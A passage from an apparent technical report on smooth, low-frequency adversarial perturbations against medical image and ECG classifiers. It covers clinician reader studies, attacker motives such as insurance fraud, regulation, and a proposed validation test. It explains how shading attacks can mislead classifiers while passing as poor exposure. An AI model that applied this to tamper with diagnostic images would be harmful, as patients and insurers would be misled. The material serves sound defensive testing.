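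Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs. In another test, they tried to pick out the altered trace in each of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. On the smooth pairs, one specialist scored 65%, which is better than guessing, and the other scored 59%, which could be chance.

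Seeing the original alongside the altered trace makes the alteration easier to spot than it would be in a clinic. It may also have made the specialists more willing to say that two nearly identical traces shared a diagnosis.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, avoided that problem by shuffling the traces. Their attack on a similar network penalised roughness, which they measured as the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples of the perturbation:

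$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

The penalty is zero for a constant offset or a steady upward or downward drift, which makes it a natural choice for an attacker who wants slow changes. The attack made the classifier give almost every recording a wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

Three cardiologists classified 12 original traces and three altered versions of each, 48 in all. All three gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. With only 12 originals, the result is still compatible with altered traces changing the diagnosis for up to about 22% of patients. The cardiologists noticed subtle disturbances but thought they might come from instrument noise. A radiologist who sees uneven brightness on a film also has an innocent explanation for it.

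Smoothing made little difference to the cardiologists' diagnoses, since they also classified the unsmoothed versions correctly. However, in 81% of comparisons with an L2 attack, most of 57 online volunteers without medical training judged the smoothed trace closer to the original.

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) computed one smooth, deliberately visible pattern for many 12-lead ECG recordings. They kept it below 15 cycles per second and limited it to 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the lead. The pattern changed the output of the network it was computed on for 82.5% of recordings, and the output of two other networks for 58.1% and 31.0%. About 90% of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of heart attack, because the pattern raised the part of the trace that rises during a heart attack.

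Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found the shapes plausible, but they don't give the number of readers or any scores. If the altered trace looks like a heart attack to a cardiologist, the network has arguably read it correctly. The same could be said of a smooth bright patch on a chest film if it looks like disease to a radiologist.

They also trained a network against ordinary PGD, and it resisted the smooth pattern 90.2% of the time. This is some evidence that adversarial training does not leave networks open to smooth changes, though an attacker who recomputed the pattern for the trained network might do better.

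These results apply only loosely to radiographs. Chen, Huang and colleagues displayed the same numbers as a line and as a strip of grey, and a small disturbance stood out much more in the line. A radiologist might therefore miss a change as large as one that a cardiologist would notice.

### Radiologists judging altered images

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested whether breast radiologists could recognise altered mammograms. They trained a generative network to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from images with cancer. The alterations changed the classifier's answer for 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Five radiologists then marked each of 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure.

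The five readers identified 29%, 35%, 44%, 51% and 71% of the altered images. The reader who caught 44% did little better than guessing, because that reader also failed to recognise 39% of the genuine images as real. But the reader who caught 35% recognised every genuine image. Neither experience nor time spent on the images predicted success.

The radiologists next studied 100 real images alongside their altered versions and a map of the differences. On a new set of 440 images, two radiologists detected clearly more fakes, one detected clearly fewer, and the other two hardly changed. The two most experienced radiologists also became worse at recognising real images.

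Zhou and colleagues asked readers whether an image was real rather than asking for a diagnosis. They altered images by adding or removing lesions, not by applying smooth shading. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* describes a similar test with four radiologists, but on entirely synthetic chest films.

None of these reader studies tested smooth changes to radiographs. The closest evidence comes from a single clinician who reread the diffusion-altered chest X-rays of Pal and colleagues, but it is unknown how smooth those changes were. It is also unknown whether radiologists would notice an optimised shading field on a chest film or change their diagnosis because of it.

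Radiologists may be vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Makino and colleagues found that blurring hardly affected how radiologists read soft tissue lesions, which suggests that they rely on coarse structure for these lesions. A smooth, lesion-sized patch changes that structure. The networks in the same study used fine detail outside the regions that the radiologists had marked as most suspicious, so networks and radiologists could fail on different images.

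### Shading and exposure faults in routine images

Smooth changes also occur in medical images without an attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists MRI bias fields among the faults that clinical images are prone to. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) includes underexposed radiographs among problems that are "not uncommon". Neither paper gives a rate. Practically every MRI scan has some bias field, so its size matters more than how often it occurs.

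MedFM-Robust measures how much such faults harm medical foundation models. It applies 40 kinds of corruption, 28 of them specific to one type of imaging, at five levels of severity. Most of its results are averages over many corruptions, so the effect of shading is hard to isolate. The brain tumour MRI results come closest to isolating it. For these, Cui and colleagues report the average effect of two MRI-specific corruptions, bias fields and ghosting (faint repeated copies of the anatomy), on two models that outline tumours.

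The score is intersection over union, the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one divided by the total area the two cover. On unaltered scans it was 0.73 to 0.88, depending on how the models had been fine-tuned. The MRI-specific corruptions lowered it by 0.004 to 0.020 on average. If that average includes only bias fields and ghosting, and ghosting did not improve the outlines, bias fields alone lowered the score by at most 0.040. In all but one of the eleven fine-tuned versions, general corruptions such as noise and blur lowered the score more than the MRI-specific ones did.

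That is a small loss, considering how strong the shading may have been. Cui and colleagues set the severity levels by structural similarity (SSIM). Multiplying a small patch by a factor *b* gives an SSIM of about

$$\left(\frac{2b}{1+b^2}\right)^2$$

apart from small constants that keep the formula stable in dark areas. Their mildest level, an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98, therefore corresponds to brightening a patch by about 15% to 39%. The harshest would require more than doubling its brightness, and some corruptions never reached that level. Even the mild end goes well beyond a budget of 8/255 in the bright parts of a scan.

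Shading is also less of a problem for outlining a tumour than for diagnosis, because the outline depends largely on edges. MedFM-Robust tests vision-language models on questions about medical images, but it includes no conventional diagnostic classifiers. Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy fell by 36.1 points from 67.0%, while the other models lost less than 8 points. These figures are averages over all the corruptions, so they don't isolate the effect of shading. Cui and colleagues describe the effect of X-ray faults as moderate, but that group includes scatter and grid patterns as well as exposure changes.

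Lin and colleagues studied a true diagnostic classifier, which looks for fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. On 640 unaltered radiographs it was right 92.03% of the time. They tried 43 altered versions of this test set. Seven of these changed brightness or contrast in ways related to shading: two rescaled the grey values of the whole image, and five enhanced local contrast at increasing strength. The table gives three of the seven:

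| Change to the radiographs | Accuracy (%) | Fractures found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Different rescaling of the whole image | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| Local contrast enhancement, weakest setting | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| Local contrast enhancement, strongest setting | 77.0 | 53.9 |

The rescaling in the table changed the result for a net one image in 640. This was a very mild test, because the images differed from the originals by only about one grey level on average, and a real exposure error can be many times larger. Digital X-ray systems also correct brightness automatically, so underexposure often appears as grain, which is high-frequency noise.

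The contrast enhancement stretches the grey values separately in each part of the image. It partly resembles multiplied shading because its gain varies across the image, but it also strengthens fine texture and depends on the image's content. At the strongest setting, the classifier found 159 of the 295 fractures, down from 269, and gave fewer false alarms. Its scores had shifted towards "normal" while the threshold stayed at 0.5, so a different threshold might recover some of the missed fractures.

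Blur did more damage than the weakest contrast enhancement, even when the blurred images were more similar to the originals. This makes sense for fractures, which are often thin lines. A pneumonia classifier looks for broad opacities and could respond quite differently to shading. None of the 43 versions included a gradient from one side of the film to the other. Mansur and colleagues also found that performance fell after they brightened chest X-rays by a factor of 2.2. Together, these results show that ordinary changes in brightness and contrast can harm a diagnostic model's performance, but they do not show how large the harm is at the shading levels that hospitals see.

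### Who could alter an image, and why

An image usually passes from the scanner to an archive, and from there to the classifier and the radiologist's workstation. Anyone who can change the file on the way can attack the classifier. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues demonstrated such access in *CT-GAN* (2019) by placing a small device on a hospital's network and intercepting CT scans. They also used a generative network to add and remove lung cancers, and the altered scans misled both radiologists and cancer-detection software. The same access would let someone add shading instead.

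Clinics have easier access to the images because they make them. Finlayson and colleagues returned to the insurance motive in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), arguing that providers and insurers already adjust their behaviour to the rules that decide payment. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe a cardiologist who alters ECGs to get past an insurer's checking software, and cite a cardiologist's conviction for billing fraud as a sign that the motive is real. Zhou and colleagues add another motive, the temptation to produce favourable results in clinical trials.

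Someone with that much access could submit another patient's image instead. Chen, Huang and colleagues reply that a heart trace is almost as individual as a fingerprint, so software that compares it with the patient's earlier recordings would catch a swap. A small perturbation leaves those personal features in place. If smooth shading is visible, a fraudster can also blame it on a badly exposed film.

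Chen, Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who, without access to the file, sends electromagnetic interference into the ECG machine during the recording. They simulated this by computing each perturbation on one recording, filtering it as a machine would, shifting it in time at random and adding it to other recordings of the same class. The simulated attack succeeded 99.64% of the time, but they lacked the equipment to try it on a real machine. An ECG machine's filter removes drifts slower than 0.05 cycles per second, while a noise filter on images lets the slowest changes through.

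The equivalent for imaging would be uneven light on the retina or an object in the X-ray beam. Such a change would occur before the image is digitally signed. But the attacker would have much less control than someone editing pixels, and would probably need to know how the image is processed before it reaches the classifier.

Any attack that leaves the visible anatomy unchanged is less useful to an attacker when a radiologist also reads the scan. Zhou and colleagues note that an expert may notice that the classifier's answer does not match the image. The risk is greater where software acts before anyone looks, for example when it checks insurance claims, sorts a queue of scans by urgency or reads heart traces from a consumer device.

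### The record of real attacks

The attacks in these studies are all demonstrations. None of the studies reports a confirmed attack of any kind on a diagnostic classifier in clinical use.

An empty record of incidents would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful smooth attack would look like a poor film followed by a wrong answer from the software, and both happen without an attacker. If *n* attacks took place and each had a probability *q* of being recognised and reported, the chance of an empty record would be

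$$(1-q)^n$$

If 50 attacks occurred and each had a 2% chance of being recognized, the chance that none was recorded would be 36%. With 150 attacks, it would still be about 5%. The 2% is invented, but the real figure could easily be lower when a clinic attacks its own images, because the people best placed to notice would be the ones responsible.

A long period without documented attacks would be stronger evidence against crude and frequent tampering, such as pasting lesions into many scans, than against subtle or rare tampering. Later scans, biopsies or surgery would often contradict images with pasted lesions. The lack of documented attacks could also mean that attackers have easier ways to make money. Someone who wants to defraud an insurer can falsify a billing code without knowing anything about neural networks.

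## What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators addressed adversarial inputs before any attack on a diagnostic classifier had been documented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists crafted inputs among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider, and the European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples explicitly. Neither specifies which perturbations a manufacturer should try or singles out smooth changes.

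### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The most relevant US document is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers what a manufacturer should include when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. The draft is marked "not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finishing it on the B-list, for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing it had moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft then. The final version will also be only advice, because "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required.

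The draft's cybersecurity section lists seven threats to AI devices. One is model evasion, in which attackers "intentionally craft or modify input samples to deceive models". This covers every perturbation discussed so far, smooth or not. The list doesn't specifically mention perturbations that vary gradually across an image. The closest entry is performance drift, where the FDA describes an attacker who slightly shifts the input data over time.

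The draft also sets two minimum tests. The first, malformed input or "fuzz" testing, feeds software broken or unexpected data to see whether it fails. A shaded chest film is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so it wouldn't cause that kind of failure. A tester could also add random patterns to X-rays and count the changed diagnoses, but the result would probably be falsely reassuring. Koga and Takemoto's random patterns changed few chest X-ray labels, while their optimised patterns of the same size changed about half.

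The second, penetration testing, has skilled people try to break into the system. They might attack the classifier, or only the network and login pages around it. The FDA leaves that choice to the manufacturer but asks it to explain why the tests suit the model's risks. A reviewer could ask about smooth perturbations at that point.

The FDA suggests defending against evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs conform to expected patterns. Either may fail to stop shading. Researchers have adversarially trained medical networks mostly on attacks with no frequency limit, and input checks may accept a shaded image because uneven exposure is an expected pattern in films. Cryptographic hashes would catch a smooth change to a stored image as easily as any other, but the draft mentions them under data poisoning, which is tampering with training data. The FDA also asks manufacturers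 to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy on unaltered images, which Pramana and colleagues saw in their adversarially trained models.

Unintentional shading falls under a different section of the draft, on performance validation, which recommends assessing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. Bias fields surely count as foreseeable. The FDA also wants results broken down by clinical site and by equipment, such as camera brand. This breakdown can reveal that a classifier fails on one scanner's shading, but only if the test set includes images from that scanner.

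The FDA recommends watching for shifts in input data after a device goes on sale. It generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which is based on similarity to a device already sold.

Deliberate and accidental shading are therefore covered in separate parts of an application, probably by separate teams. Comparing optimised with random shading fields would show how much of a failure is due to an attacker, but this comparison has no obvious place in either part.

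### The law behind the guidance

The binding rule is section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023 and covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A classifier running on a hospital network would normally qualify. The manufacturer must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale and an inventory of software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and failing to do so is a prohibited act. The section does not mention adversarial inputs or prescribe any test.

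The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, is its final guidance on meeting that duty. It applies to devices with software, explicitly including those containing AI, whether or not they go online. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) says the revision mainly aligns the guidance with new quality-management rules, and notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. According to the consultancy Johner Institute, the tests the FDA recommends include penetration and fuzz testing, static and dynamic code analysis, and analysis of the attack surface (the points where an attacker could get in).

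These tests look for coding mistakes and unsecured connections, which makes sense for ordinary software, but a classifier can misread a shaded film while running exactly the code its developers wrote.

Two passages in the guidance could still apply to these attacks. The FDA wants manufacturers to treat exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure. Finlayson and colleagues published their attack on a chest X-ray classifier in 2018, so a reviewer could argue that this weakness is known, although the FDA does not say whether it counts. The FDA also expects manufacturers to control risks in the worst-case environment, such as the least secure network they expect a hospital to have, so they would find it hard to argue that hospitals keep attackers away from the images.

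The guidance is most useful against tampering in transit. One of its five security objectives is authenticity, which includes integrity, and the digital signatures that Levy and colleagues recommend would help meet that objective.

### CR515 and what reviewers ask

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body, gives more detail on machine-learning threats in *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), known as CR515. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, the report supplements SW96, AAMI's general standard on security risk, and covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that CR515 lists 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion, in which crafted inputs cause misclassifications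 while the device is in use.

The FDA added CR515 to its database of recognised standards on 22 December 2025, with recognition marked "complete". AAMI (2026) welcomed this and called the report its main guidance on the subject. Recognition does not make CR515 compulsory. The FDA describes its list as help for manufacturers who choose to declare conformity, in a notice titled after the law that set up the recognition system (*Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*, 2026).

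Espinosa, in *AAMI CR515:2025*, describes CR515 as a catalogue of threats that feeds into the risk assessment under SW96, so it also does not appear to be a test method. Espinosa adds that committees write consensus reports like this one when they think formal requirements would be premature. SW96 scores a threat by how easily someone could exploit it, not by how often it has happened, so the lack of documented attacks would not be enough to dismiss evasion.

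Espinosa describes evasion as perturbing inputs so that the output flips "while a clinician sees nothing unusual". This description is too narrow for smooth attacks, because a radiologist may see the shading and attribute it to the exposure. A manufacturer who took it literally could leave visible shading out of its analysis.

FDA reviewers' questions seem to go beyond the formal documents. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices. The questions have surprised companies whose products do not connect to the internet and have, for example, a single USB port. But the firm's example questions concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, not evasion. The firm gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how often reviewers have asked about perturbed images.

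Espinosa, who runs Blue Goat Cyber, expects reviewers to ask what happens when someone attacks the model, and says the firm includes adversarial inputs in its penetration tests. The firm sells those tests to manufacturers, so Espinosa's view of what reviewers want should carry somewhat less weight.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further in one respect, because it covers adversarial inputs in binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(5) requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Under the "where appropriate" wording, the manufacturer judges whether a given device needs such measures, and the assessor has to agree.

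A separate article requires testing of high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but does not say that the tests must include attacks. The Act explicitly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

Article 15 also separates faults from attacks, much as the FDA does. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include a badly exposed film. The fifth covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. A clinic that alters its own images, the case that worried Finlayson and colleagues, is an authorised user of the software, so a manufacturer could argue that the article does not apply. It may still apply, because the later wording on adversarial examples does not repeat the limit to third parties.

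The AI Act works alongside the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. That regulation requires software to follow the state of the art in risk management, information security, verification and validation, but does not mention adversarial inputs. Diagnostic software usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. This requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act, and a single assessment is meant to cover both laws.

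The duties in Article 15 of the AI Act do not yet bind makers of diagnostic classifiers. They were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone that date to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where Article 15 does not apply directly. If that proposal passed, Article 15, the only binding text that names adversarial examples, might apply to these classifiers later, through rules written for medical devices, or not at all.

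### International principles and technical standards

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2021, its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, issued its own version in January 2025. The principles include sound security practice and testing under clinically relevant conditions. Uneven exposure is one such condition, so the testing principle supports tests with natural shading. Tests with optimised low-frequency perturbations are harder to justify under that principle.

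ISO 14971, the main international standard for risk management in medical devices, is also getting an addition on machine learning. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Medical devices*, the addition covers information security and the evaluation of trained models, among other topics, but does not change the requirements of ISO 14971. It will help manufacturers think about the risk without adding a test.

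ISO/IEC 24029 is a voluntary standard on neural network robustness. Its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove that no input in a defined region changes the output. The assessor has to define the region, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A small L2 region excludes ordinary changes in shading, and the Shadow Attack exploited that gap. A region built from smooth shading fields would be more informative for a hospital.

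NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks covers evasion at length. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a smooth perturbation can fall into any of its categories. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but its common terms are useful when a manufacturer claims a "black-box" result that NIST would call grey-box.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | Names adversarial inputs? | Test or risk assessment? | Kind of perturbation specified |
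|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft advice | Yes, as model evasion | Both; fuzz and penetration tests as a minimum | None |
| Section 524B | Binding law | No | Processes and plans | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final advice | No, but covers AI devices | Both; general security tests | None |
| CR515 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA | Yes, as evasion | Risk assessment | None in published summaries |
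| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable to devices | Yes | Protective measures where appropriate | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding law | No | Both, in general terms | None |
| Good machine learning practice | Voluntary | No | Testing in clinically relevant conditions | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029, part 2 | Voluntary | Covers robustness to changed inputs | Methods of proof | Left to the assessor |
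| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Yes, in detail | Neither | Many attacks described, none required |

### Should regulators prescribe attacks?

If a regulator doesn't specify the test, manufacturers can choose an easy one. In Levy and colleagues' tests, a defence for lung nodule scans held up well against the attack its inventors chose but failed completely against an adaptive one. This can happen without bad faith, because people who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind.

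Manufacturers have just as much freedom to choose the size of the perturbation. Koga and Takemoto's attack success rates varied widely, partly because some attacks were allowed larger perturbations than others. If every manufacturer sets its own limit, a hospital cannot compare the robustness of two products. The 510(k) route makes this worse because it compares a new device with an older one, and if nobody tested the older device against attacks, there is no figure to match.

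The FDA's draft already names two minimum tests, so adding a third for the classifier itself would be a modest step. The existing two were designed for software in general, and a manufacturer could pass both without ever testing the model on an X-ray altered to mislead it.

Opponents of prescriptive rules can reply that a fixed list goes out of date. The FDA acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that security controls may weaken as new attacks emerge, and it prefers to let manufacturers choose among frameworks. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes the result as threat modelling from a bad actor's point of view, which can adapt when attackers do. A list also encourages manufacturers to train their networks against the listed attacks. If a regulator had named PGD in 2018, it would probably have encouraged training against PGD,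 which may protect a network from PGD and its close relatives but leave it vulnerable to other attacks.

A single limit for every type of scan would also be too strict for some devices and meaningless for others. A limit of 8/255 has a clear meaning for noise on a greyscale film, but it doesn't suit bias fields or compression attacks like VAFA.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction", whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comment is about generative devices, not adversarial attacks. In January, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, the FDA commissioner planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's digital health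 guidances and to take AI policy in a "deregulatory direction", with more emphasis on monitoring products after sale.

In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency doubts whether exhaustive testing of inputs and outputs is practical for these devices, and is considering benchmarks of clinical competence instead. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

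This argument seems weak for a conventional classifier. Nobody can test every possible X-ray either, but an attack only searches for the worst case within stated limits, and a classifier with a fixed input size and a single score is about as easy to search as any AI device could be. Monitoring after sale is also a poor substitute for testing, because a successful smooth attack is hard to tell from a bad film. Monitoring might pick up accidental shading faults if they were common enough.

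Signatures and access controls are worthwhile because an attacker who cannot reach an image cannot alter it. Some would therefore leave the whole matter to hospital security, but these measures do not cover unintended shading or clinics that alter their own images.

The objections to prescriptive rules are strongest against a rule that specifies one algorithm, one perturbation budget and one pass mark. They are much weaker against requiring manufacturers to search a named class of changes, including smooth shading, and to report what they found and how thoroughly they searched. A pass mark would be premature, because nobody has measured how often optimised shading changes a diagnosis at the levels seen in hospitals, or whether radiologists would catch it. Manufacturers' reports would be one of the few ways to find out.

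## What a validation test should contain

Nobody seems to have published a complete test for smooth changes to medical images, but most of the parts exist. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose that developers list in advance the conditions a model must withstand in its task and write a few tests for each. Of the more than 50 biomedical models they examined, 31.4% came with no robustness assessment. The table applies their idea to smooth changes for a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays.

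| Part of the test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Fix the patients, setting, equipment and operating point | Published proposals for medical AI |
| State what the attacker can see and change | Published taxonomies of attacks |
| Attack low, middle and high frequencies with equal numbers of coefficients and equal budgets | Published design for photographs; using it on X-rays, with an extra band, is an inference |
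| Search for the worst shading and exposure | Published attacks; taking the limits from real equipment is an inference |
| Run a random control for every attack | Published for noise in frequency bands; an inference for shading |
| Send every image through the full pipeline | Published as a general principle; an inference for attacks |
| Adapt the attack to any defence | Published practice in security research |
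| Have readers check the images that flipped | Published as a suggestion |

### Use, threshold and attacker

According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), validation should specify the target population, setting, user, how the images are acquired, the operating threshold and the clinical action that follows. The threshold sets how far an attacker has to move a score. The clinical action determines which error does more harm. For example, a missed pneumonia is worse than a false alarm in software that sorts scans by urgency, but the reverse is true in software that checks insurance claims.

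Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, divide the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and would tolerate less deviation where the risk is higher. They compare two published evaluations of medical classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of attack, while the other tested a tuberculosis classifier for chest X-rays only on images from a different country. They attribute the difference to context. I think the tuberculosis evaluation is a poor precedent for chest X-rays, because researchers have repeatedly and successfully attacked chest X-ray classifiers.

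The test should include at least two kinds of attacker. One has the classifier's weights, which is the worst case and is easy for a manufacturer to simulate. The other can shade a film but knows nothing about the classifier, and the random controls cover that case.

### Frequency bands of equal size

The frequency masks in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* supply the design. The low mask keeps the top-left block of the DCT, with side *rd*. The high mask keeps everything outside a larger top-left square, and the middle mask keeps a ring between two squares. All three contain *r*²*d*² coefficients if the side of the high mask's square is

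$$d\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

and the two squares that bound the ring have sides

$$d\sqrt{\tfrac{1-r^2}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad d\sqrt{\tfrac{1+r^2}{2}}$$

For a 224 × 224 grey image and *r* = 1/8, each band has 784 coefficients. Rounding the squares to whole numbers makes the counts slightly unequal, so the tester has to add or drop a few coefficients.

| Band | Half-waves along the faster side | Wavelength in pixels | Wavelength on a 35 cm film |
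|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 27 | 16.6 or more | 26 mm or more |
| Extra middle band (inferred) | 56 to 62 | about 7 to 8 | 11 to 13 mm |
| Middle, as published | about 157 to 159 | 2.8 | 4.4 mm |
| High, as published | 222 and 223 | 2.0 | 3.1 mm |

The published middle band comes from the middle of the list of coefficients, most of which are high-frequency, so at this image size it tests detail less than three pixels wide. None of the published bands covers wavelengths between about 5 and 26 mm, the size of many lung nodules, so the table adds a band there.

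An L2 budget is better for this comparison because it keeps a smooth pattern smooth. The tester should also run an attack with the same budget and no frequency limit. That attack can use every perturbation the band attacks can, so if a band attack beats it, the unrestricted search has stopped too early. The low-frequency mask beat the unrestricted attack on defended ImageNet networks, so those networks' good results against ordinary attacks partly reflected a weak search.

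### Shading and exposure within measured ranges

A per-pixel limit is a poor way to constrain shading perturbations, so the test should base its limits on the shading that real equipment produces. X-ray tubes, for example, emit a weaker beam towards one end (the heel effect). *Patient radiation dosimetry for fluoroscopically guided interventions* reports a difference of about 35% between the two ends of a large field. Digital systems mostly correct for this by dividing each image by a stored record of the beam's unevenness.

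The correction doubles the gradient if a portable detector is put in its holder the opposite way round from how it was calibrated. *Evaluation of cassette‐based digital radiography detectors using standardized image quality metrics* reports an edge-to-edge gradient of 33% in this case, enough for radiologists to complain about clinical images.

A defensible upper limit for a chest X-ray test is 33%, because this fault has appeared in real patients' films. This limit lets log *b* vary by about 0.14 either way, which can change bright pixels by much more than a budget of 8/255 allows. The tester should also try limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, since a correctly calibrated detector should leave much less shading than a reversed one.

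Hospitals could supply better limits from their own records. The *ACPSEM position paper*, from the Australasian college for medical physicists, warns that shading can mimic or hide disease. It recommends measuring uniformity at the centre and four corners of a blank exposure, when a system is installed and every two years after that. Measurements at five spots can miss a smooth patch of shading between them, so the tester should ask for the whole blank image.

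The search then works like PGD, but the gradient steps adjust the control points of a coarse grid instead of the pixels. The tester should fix the number of points in advance, because a finer grid allows more harmful fields. The 4 by 4 grid that Chen and Qin's group used for MRI is a reasonable start. Tian and colleagues' polynomial field lacked a firm limit on brightness, but it would also work with one.

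Exposure is simpler because it is one number. X-ray systems record an exposure index (EI), which measures the radiation that reached the detector. They also record a deviation index, which *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters* defines as

$$\mathrm{DI} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{EI}}{\mathrm{EI}_T}\right)$$

where EI_T is the target. A deviation index of +3 means twice the intended exposure, and −3 means half. AbuAzzah, Alrehily and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232*, studied the index across several vendors using the data that X-ray systems routinely store with each image. They warn that a badly chosen target shifts the deviation index systematically, so the exposure index itself is a safer guide to the range.

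To test exposure, the tester should scale the raw detector signal, add the extra grain that a low exposure produces, and let the manufacturer's software process the result. Doubling the brightness of a finished film would miss the effect of automatic brightness correction, which can make an overexposed film look normal. Trying 50 exposures across the range is enough, and no gradients are needed. The shading search covers Cheng and colleagues' attack, which varied the exposure from place to place.

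### Controls, pipeline and defences

The single-band noise in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* can serve as the random control for the frequency bands. For shading, the tester can draw 100 random fields per film from the same grid and with the same limits, then record the average and worst results.

The average is a form of what Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, call probabilistic robustness. With *T* a random change, *f* the classifier and *y* the correct label, it is

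$$R(x) = \Pr_T\big(f(T(x)) = y\big)$$

The worst of the 100 estimates what someone could achieve by trial and error.

The tester should alter the file that leaves the scanner and run it through every later step. Suppose the software shrinks a film 2,240 pixels wide to 224 by averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. Averaging cuts random static to a tenth of its amplitude but leaves smooth shading almost unchanged. An attacker can prevent this loss by changing all 100 pixels in a block by the same amount, but a test on the small image alone would not show which attacks need that adjustment. Windowing and normalisation can also remove a change before it reaches the classifier, or clip it and create an edge.

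Some of these steps, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. The tester can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and restore it when checking the result. If the product includes a detector, the attack should include the detector's score in its loss, as Levy and colleagues did in their adaptive attacks. If the product averages over random copies, the attack should average its gradients over random copies too.

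### What to count

Many studies report only the attack success rate, which Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue is not enough. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, they ran 3,500 combinations of networks, attacks, perturbation budgets and medical datasets, and found almost no correlation between the success rate and either the size of the perturbation or SSIM. When attacks transferred between convolutional networks, the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255.

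The missing correlation is probably an artefact. The networks had ImageNet weights and no medical training, and Curl and colleagues counted every image misclassified after the perturbation as a success. A network that guesses among five, seven or nine classes is wrong 80%, 86% or 89% of the time before any attack, so a larger budget can add few errors.

Their recommendation is still sound, because a success rate alone doesn't measure how large or visible the change is. But some of the extra measures they used add little. PSNR, a standard measure of image quality, is the L2 size on another scale, so the two had a rank correlation of −1. Pixel measures are also poorly suited to shading, for the same reason that pixel budgets are.

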